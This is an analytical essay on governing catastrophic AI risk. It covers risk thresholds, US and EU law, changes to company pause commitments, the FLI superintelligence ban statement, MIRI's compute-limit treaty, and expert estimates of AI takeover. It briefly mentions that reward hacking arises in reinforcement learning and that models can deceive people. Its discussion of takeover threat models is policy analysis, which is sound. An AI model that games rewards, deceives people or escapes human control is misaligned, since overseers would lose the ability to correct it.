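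For an irreversible failure, the marginal risk of a launch also shrinks as other companies take more risk. Suppose one company's launch has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, independent of what anyone else does. If nobody else is taking such risks, the launch adds 10 percentage points to the total. If other companies have already brought the total to 50 per cent, it adds only 5, because half the time they would have ended humanity anyway. At 90 per cent, it adds 1. Judged by marginal risk, a company therefore looks more responsible when its rivals are more reckless, even though its own launch is just as dangerous.

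### Proposals for limits on risk

Several researchers want companies to state limits on risk as well as on ability. A risk limit might forbid an AI system from adding more than a given number of percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack above a certain size. Governments have been considering the question too. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) consulted 166 experts in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* because nobody had settled which thresholds were appropriate or how to set them.

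*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal. It calls for a common minimum standard that outsiders can check and any company may exceed. It builds on a 2024 proposal by Koessler and colleagues, who recommended using risk estimates to set capability thresholds. Companies would still make day-to-day decisions by testing what their models can do, but they would have to justify the level of capability that triggers action.

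For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and multiply it by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet, lower for access restricted to trusted customers, and possibly higher for open weights.

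In a hypothetical example, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, 10 per cent succeed and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. With AI, they make 1,500 attempts and 12 per cent succeed, for a total of $180 million. The model therefore adds $80 million a year if anyone can use it, or $20 million if restricting it to trusted customers cuts the added cost to a quarter.

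The real inputs are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. They chose many of their other figures themselves, as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a minimum standard.

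Like any expected loss, the result doesn't distinguish between many small losses and a small chance of a huge one. An added $80 million a year could mean 80 ordinary thefts of $1 million each, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of an $80 billion attack that shuts down a country's power grid.

Anterola and colleagues do not set a limit on expected harm for loss of control. They include it among the dangers that could grow if AI automates AI research, and for that whole area they propose watching the speed of progress. The method is to measure how fast AI is improving and check whether a new model breaks the trend. This is practical, and it covers the language that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already use. But it would not detect a steady advance towards a dangerous system, because a model that stays on the existing trend will pass even if that trend leads to a critical try in two years.

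*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts frontier AI practice with established risk management, where an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses anything. Kent wanted physicists to do the same. A company that decides what risk is acceptable only after seeing the results will be under pressure to accept whatever it finds.

### What the law requires

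California and New York have both passed laws on the most advanced AI models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act respectively. In Anterola and colleagues' summary, both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The figure of 50 happens to be almost the same as HSE's, but HSE attaches a frequency to it. The American definition specifies how bad an outcome has to be before the law applies, but not how likely. It also has no upper tier, so an accident that injures 60 people falls into the same category as one that kills everybody.

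SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers the models they use internally as well as those they release. Internal use matters for irreversible failure because developers run their strongest models internally first. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable but sets no minimum for what they must contain, so a company that promises little is hard to find in violation.

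The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain requirements. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and are supposed to proceed only if a model meets them. The code also asks them to model and estimate risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on any. The EU goes further than California by making companies decide what risk is acceptable, but it does not set a maximum probability for any harm.

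The strictest wording from a US government body is in voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes its recommendation that when a system poses unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks well enough. Read literally, this means that a company whose own leader puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent should stop now.

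### How company promises changed in 2026

Voluntary promises weakened in one important respect during 2026. METR compared twelve companies' policies in 2025 and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its new policy also dropped the separate threshold for cyberattacks, though the company continued to test for them. An earlier version had left that threshold undecided.

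Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on several developers. This reasoning has some force, because if one company stops and its rivals continue, the world may face nearly the same danger with a less careful company in the lead. But a promise to stop only when others do cannot protect anyone until there is an agreement, and every company can give the same reason for waiting. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, which is consistent with wanting a pause that applies to everyone.

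OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a version of such an agreement on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

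They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 every time has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to 1 in 5, its perplexity falls to 5. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a company can calculate without designing a new test for each ability.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a cap on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That objection is serious for safety too, because reward hacking arises in this kind of training. The cap could steer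 companies towards the methods most likely to teach a model to cheat.

Of all these rules and promises, OpenAI's proposal takes most account of irreversibility. It would require evidence before the dangerous step, and it would bind several companies, so none could excuse a launch by pointing to another. But it is still a capability threshold, and safeguards could count as "adequate" whether they left a 1 in 10 risk or a 1 in 10 million risk. It also doesn't limit how many companies may pass each level, or how many models they may then deploy.

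Nuclear sites with several facilities often handle that last problem by giving each facility a quota of risk, according to ONR, and inspectors compare the sum with the limit for the whole site. AI developers could divide a global limit in the same way. If governments accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of irreversible failure each year and companies released 20 powerful models a year, an equal share would allow each release a 1 in 200,000 chance. That annual limit would be far higher than any extrapolation from HSE's figures. A new developer would have to obtain part of another developer's quota. No law or company policy described here sets such a global limit.

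## Should development wait for a scientific consensus on safety?

Some campaigners want governments to forbid the most dangerous step until scientists agree that people can take it safely, rather than share out the risk. The best-known version of this demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, launched in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in".

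### One sentence, two conditions

People who agree on little else signed the statement against building superintelligence for now. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Prince Harry. Soon after the launch, the blogger thezvi counted 32,214 signatures (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*).

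In a US poll that FLI published at the same time, 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Five per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the 95 per cent would include anyone who wanted a few safety rules or had no opinion.

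In an earlier and more famous letter, published in March 2023, FLI asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to step in if the companies could not arrange this quickly. The companies kept training. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not propose a particular policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it.

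The pause letter applied to the next models and set a minimum length for the pause. The Statement does not cover today's AI and gives no dates. The lack of dates is in one respect an improvement, because waiting is worth little unless people learn something, and a six-month pause can end before they have. But it also means that nobody can say when the prohibition would end.

### What lawmakers made of it

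In the US Senate in March 2026, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* quoted both the Statement and the pause letter among the reasons for halting the construction of large AI data centres. The halt would end through legislation rather than scientific consensus. Congress would have to pass laws under which the federal government approves AI products before their release, workers share in the gains, and new data centres don't raise anyone's electricity bill.

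Six months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* does not lift the ban if scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, so the ban would be permanent unless Congress repealed it. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal department had rules in place. A board of experts would advise the department, but they would not have to agree. A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has not become law.

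FLI itself has moved in the same direction. In *Statement*, a response to a week of speeches about AI at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before developers build them and again before release. He also called for companies to be liable for harm and for a halt to work on AI that improves itself. Officials can run a licensing system, but it is much harder to see how they would administer a requirement for scientific consensus.

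The most detailed design for a prohibition is in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The paper quotes the Statement and describes how governments could carry it out. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations.

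| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Coalition officials approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict: training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the maximum computing power. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which let developers build a stronger model with the same computing power.

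Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and authoritarian governments might gain new opportunities. They expect the halt to last decades if necessary, and concede that the political will does not exist yet. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. So even under this proposal, two governments would have most of the say over when to relax the limits, whatever scientists thought.

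### From irreversibility to consensus

The case for the consensus condition starts from the fact that nobody can correct an irreversible failure afterwards. The judgement that a system is safe therefore has to be right in advance. From there the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever wants to take the risk should have to show that it is acceptable. Critics should not have to prove that it isn't.
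2. Developers should not judge their own evidence. They gain from a favourable verdict, and if each of them may decide alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody.
3. The people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it, so they should have a say.
4. Therefore development should wait for scientists in general to agree that it is safe, and for the public to accept it.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, describes it in terms of the first step, as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers say could kill everyone. Anthony Aguirre of FLI appeals to the third step when he complains that no developer has been "asking humanity if this is OK".

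The conclusion doesn't follow, though the rest of the argument is reasonable. An independent regulator could also put the burden of proof on developers, overrule the optimists and answer to voters. So could a regulator who enforced a numerical limit on risk or demanded a safety case.

| What permission depends on | Who judges | Main weakness for an irreversible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Experts at large | Nobody has said how to measure it |
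| An independent regulator's approval | Officials with legal powers | Politicians or industry may lean on them |
| A numerical risk limit | Whoever estimates the risk | The estimate may be little better than a guess |
| A safety case | Reviewers of the argument | One mistake that everyone overlooks |

A better argument for consensus in particular is that, without a theory of the hazard or a record of past failures, disagreement among experts is one of the few warning signs available. If experts who know the same evidence still put the risk anywhere from nearly zero to nearly certain, the evidence must be weak, and a regulator who approves a system is betting that one group is right.

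But a risk limit can also account for that disagreement. Suppose four fifths of experts put the risk from a system at 0.1 per cent and the rest put it at 20 per cent. A regulator who weighted them all equally would estimate the risk at about 4 per cent (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 20) and would refuse permission under any limit that other industries would recognise. The minority's estimate would be enough to block the system, even though the minority had no veto. The regulator could also give less weight to experts on either side who argue badly, which a head count does not allow.

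The possibility of an irreversible failure is therefore a reason to have safety judged in advance, independently and to a demanding standard. Widespread expert agreement would be strong evidence of safety, but it doesn't follow that the law must require such agreement.

### What would experts have to agree on?

The Statement asks for agreement that superintelligence "will be done safely", while MIRI asks for a consensus that "we can do so without destroying ourselves". A scientist might believe that a careful team could build a safe superintelligence, but that the companies now racing to build one would not be careful. That scientist could agree with MIRI's claim but not the Statement's, which also depends on how developers actually behave.

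The Statement also doesn't specify how much risk "safely" allows. Someone who would accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction could join the consensus alongside someone who would accept only 1 in a million. In the press release for the Statement, Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to build systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them, which is a standard that ordinary tools such as kitchen knives don't meet.

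The choice of whose opinions to count matters just as much. Specialists in AI safety know the arguments best, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Other AI researchers know how models work but may never have studied how one could seize power. Company staff can see unreleased systems, but they may own shares whose value depends on the answer.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much estimates of the risk can differ between groups. Before a discussion at Harvard University, the audience put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at about 50 per cent on average. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers who answered a slightly different question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The audience was not a random sample, since its members had chosen to attend an event on the subject.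 Still, the choice of panel could largely determine what consensus it reached.

A rule requiring scientific consensus must specify how many experts have to agree. If a design is safe and each of 100 experts has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising this, the design will pass only about 0.6 per cent of the time when 90 must agree, but about 99 per cent of the time when 70 must. If each expert instead had an independent 50 per cent chance of mistaking an unsafe design for a safe one, that design would get 70 votes only about once in 25,000 attempts. A threshold of 70 may therefore be strict enough if the experts err independently, but if they all relied on the same misleading test, even unanimity would be no protection.

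### Counting opinions and weighing evidence

The largest attempt so far to measure a consensus by asking people is the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which had 2,778 respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and relayed the complaint that speculative scenarios distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that four wordings produced similar results, with a median of 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other.

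That is good evidence that the exact wording mattered little once the survey had asked for a probability. Open questions can give a very different impression. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey in which only 3 per cent of AI researchers brought up existential risk when asked about their concerns. The two results are compatible, because a person can think that extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still mention misinformation first.

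Even perfect agreement may be worth little if the opinions are not independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10.0 per cent, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among human experts. That agreement is no reason for reassurance or alarm, because the models learned from much the same text. Human experts who read the same few papers can have the same problem to a lesser degree.

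Scientific assessment bodies offer an alternative to surveying experts. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, describes what the evidence supports and where experts disagree, and the United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI. Such bodies can explain why experts disagree, which a survey's average conceals. They could also identify an emerging consensus without a percentage threshold set in advance, though the report has not yet found one.

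The scientific consensus on climate change and the one on vaccines, which supporters of the Statement might cite as precedents, both rest on data that nobody has for superintelligence. Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature readings, ancient air trapped in ice, and physics that anyone can check in a laboratory. Vaccine trials compare thousands of people who received the vaccine with similar people who did not.

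Vaccine safety also depends on correcting mistakes after approval. The first rotavirus vaccine on the US market passed its trials, but its manufacturer withdrew it in 1999, about a year after approval, because it had caused a rare bowel obstruction in infants. Doctors could trust the next vaccine partly because the system had caught the fault in the previous one. A consensus on superintelligence would have to form without that kind of record. It would need a theory strong enough for people to agree before the test, more like the physics that ruled out a burning atmosphere.

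Scientists need less evidence to agree that something is dangerous than to agree that it is safe. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria needed only a plausible route to disaster that nobody could rule out. To reach the consensus in the Statement, scientists would have to rule out every such route, or at least all but the very unlikely ones.

### Where experts stand in late 2026

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wants a pause now. He thinks experts will not settle their disagreements in time, and he doesn't expect answers "until it's too late to change course". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, though he is "not claiming precision". The figure reflects how many basic questions remain open.

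Irving's argument supports the Statement but also creates a difficulty for it. If the disputes will not end soon, governments cannot wait for a consensus on danger before they act. But the consensus on safety that would lift a prohibition may then not arrive for a very long time either.

Some people at the leading companies hold similar views. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In a reply reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, agreed that people building AI really do believe it could kill everyone, and put the risk above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction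 at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

The most striking change is in Paul Christiano, who had long argued against Yudkowsky that people would learn a great deal from weaker systems. Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He defined a takeover as AI systems making the decisions that matter on Earth, with people unable to stop them. He thought many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require it.

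A week later Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of AI takeover at about 10 per cent for the next year alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds that Christiano thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. A steady 10 per cent a year comes to 27 per cent over three years, and reaching 50 per cent would take about 21 per cent a year, so the two forecasts are consistent only if the annual risk rises significantly above 10 per cent.

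These estimates measure different things. Hubinger's is about everyone dying within ten years, Christiano's is about losing control within one or three years, and the 2023 survey set no deadline in the question that produced the 5 per cent median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures ranging from effectively zero to 99.9 per cent, and also warns that definitions of "doom" vary and many experts name no date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to work out the odds.

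Some people still think the risk is small. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has called it negligible. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety, meaning ordinary work on making systems reliable, from what he calls "AI doom". He was responding to a dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander, which did not narrow their disagreement. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

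The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), is a more typical intelligent outsider. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and wanted more people to think about it seriously.

Even people who are equally alarmed disagree about the science. In an August debate written up by gustaf (2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky said he thought current human institutions could not align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving thought the companies' plans could work, though nobody had a strong argument that they would. Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

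There is no consensus that superintelligence would be safe, since half the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 per cent or more. There may be more agreement about what to do, because someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent can both want to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to do so.

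Public opinion in the United States also favours slowing down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be a government priority. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Polls about the pace of AI cannot show what "strong public buy-in" for superintelligence would look like. These polls also leave out the roughly 96 per cent of humanity who live outside the United States and would face the same risk.

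### Could the condition ever be met?

One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology in history, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. The policy analyst Dean Ball made a more careful version of the complaint. He told Scott Alexander that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence, but that the words "until proven safe" worried him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the Statement and assumed it included those words as a concession to people like Ball.

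Scientists can reach a consensus on safety without proof. Most accept that flying is safe, though no one has proved that the next flight will land. Thezvi doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, since never building it also has large downsides. The comparison with fire is weak because people could put out early fires and try again.

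The objection is much stronger if nobody has defined the condition. Opponents of superintelligence could always say that the consensus was not yet broad enough, and developers could claim a consensus as soon as their own scientists agreed. A government that adopted the condition would at least need to decide who makes the judgement, what claim they judge and how much risk to accept, which would amount to creating a regulator with a risk limit.

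Alexander defends the Statement's vagueness, arguing that a short statement lets people discover how many others share their concern, and that detailed plans can follow. Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters could demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He is right, and this is a good reason not to copy the Statement's wording into a law, but a much weaker reason not to sign it.

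### Building in order to learn

Ball's deeper worry was that the prohibition might make existing safety research impossible. If researchers can learn how to control powerful AI only by building it, a ban that lasts until they know how would keep them from learning.

As written, the Statement forbids only superintelligence, so researchers could keep studying weaker systems. MIRI's version would restrict them much more by forbidding training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Researchers could study existing models but could not train new ones of the same size to test a better method. MIRI accepts this because it fears that even work on systems short of superintelligence could lead to AI that automates the rest of the research.

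Christiano's hopes for alignment show why the choice is difficult. He expects better ways of grading models to help for the next few generations. After that, according to Patel, the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while AI progress is accelerating. If safety can't be reached any other way, prohibiting those systems would also prevent a consensus on safety. But if there is another way, relying on them would mean trusting the solution to systems people had not yet learned to control. Nobody knows how much help researchers need from AI that strong, and a reasonable person's view of the Statement may depend more on that than on any survey.

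One compromise would let researchers build stronger systems in stages, with independent approval required for each. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes part of this approach. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that companies would submit plans to the new department before development and need its final approval before public deployment. But the Act would still forbid the last stage, however well the earlier ones had gone.

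### Rivals and definitions

A country that waits alone may gain very little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. President Trump has repeatedly described AI as a race that the United States must win, and in September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

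Yet some of the rivals say they would stop if the others did. Sanders's data-centre bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying so. Inspectors could also verify an agreement, at least for now, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips. If better algorithms let people build superintelligence on a few chips, inspectors would have far more to watch, so those who think an agreement is feasible have a reason to want it soon.

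Theft is another way for rivals to catch up. According to Constantin, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, because intruders he called "extremely unsophisticated" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company slowed down for safety after a rival had stolen its methods, the rival could carry on. Christiano thinks the security problem would take months, perhaps a year, to fix, and admits that few people share his view. This wait would be much more limited than waiting for a scientific consensus, and engineers could check whether the algorithms were protected.

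Any ban also has to define what it forbids. The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It would be hard to confirm that a system met this description until after it was built, which would be too late. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses a much wider definition, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human performance over a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify. The Act also covers "precursor" abilities such as the ability to deceive people, which a model that can play the party game Mafia already has.

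Casar says that the bill would not stop all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. But a court would go by the text, and a scientist who used a general model to design drugs could not be sure whether the bill covered it. Limits on computing power are much clearer, but officials would have to keep lowering them as algorithms improve. A few years from now, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could be far more capable than one trained with the same number today. Each time officials lowered the limit, it would catch more harmless work.

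In 2025, thezvi could answer many critics of a ban on superintelligence by pointing out that they did not expect it for years, so they would lose nothing in the meantime. That reply is weaker now that Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If he is right, a ban would affect the companies' next few models, and which ones would depend on how it defined superintelligence.

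### When the experts are captured or wrong

If development had to wait for a consensus, influencing that consensus would be worth a great deal of money. AI companies employ many of the leading researchers, pay for much of the research and control access to the strongest models. They could get a favourable consensus without bribing anyone, by hiring optimists and showing outsiders only some of the evidence. Campaigners could also distort it by treating every doubt as a reason for delay. Particle colliders are a mild precedent, since the laboratories chose most of the physicists who reviewed the colliders' safety.

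Experts can also be sincere and independent but still wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the consensus is wrong, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction in that case, the total risk of extinction is at least 1 in 1,000 by the formula Ord and colleagues applied to particle colliders. That is at least ten times the yearly limit British regulators set on the risk of death for a member of the public.

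Ball argues that a worldwide ban would require an organisation with almost unchecked power, which could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. MIRI's design does give its executive council great power over chips and research, although Scher and colleagues believe the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Other readers replied to Ball that governments already ban dangerous technologies without creating a world government.

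Most of these dangers are greatest when the same group judges the evidence and controls the decision. Governments could separate these roles. Scientists would publish their assessment, including the dissenters' estimates, and a regulator would make the decision and could lose their job for ignoring the assessment. Critics could then challenge specific claims before anyone switched the system on.
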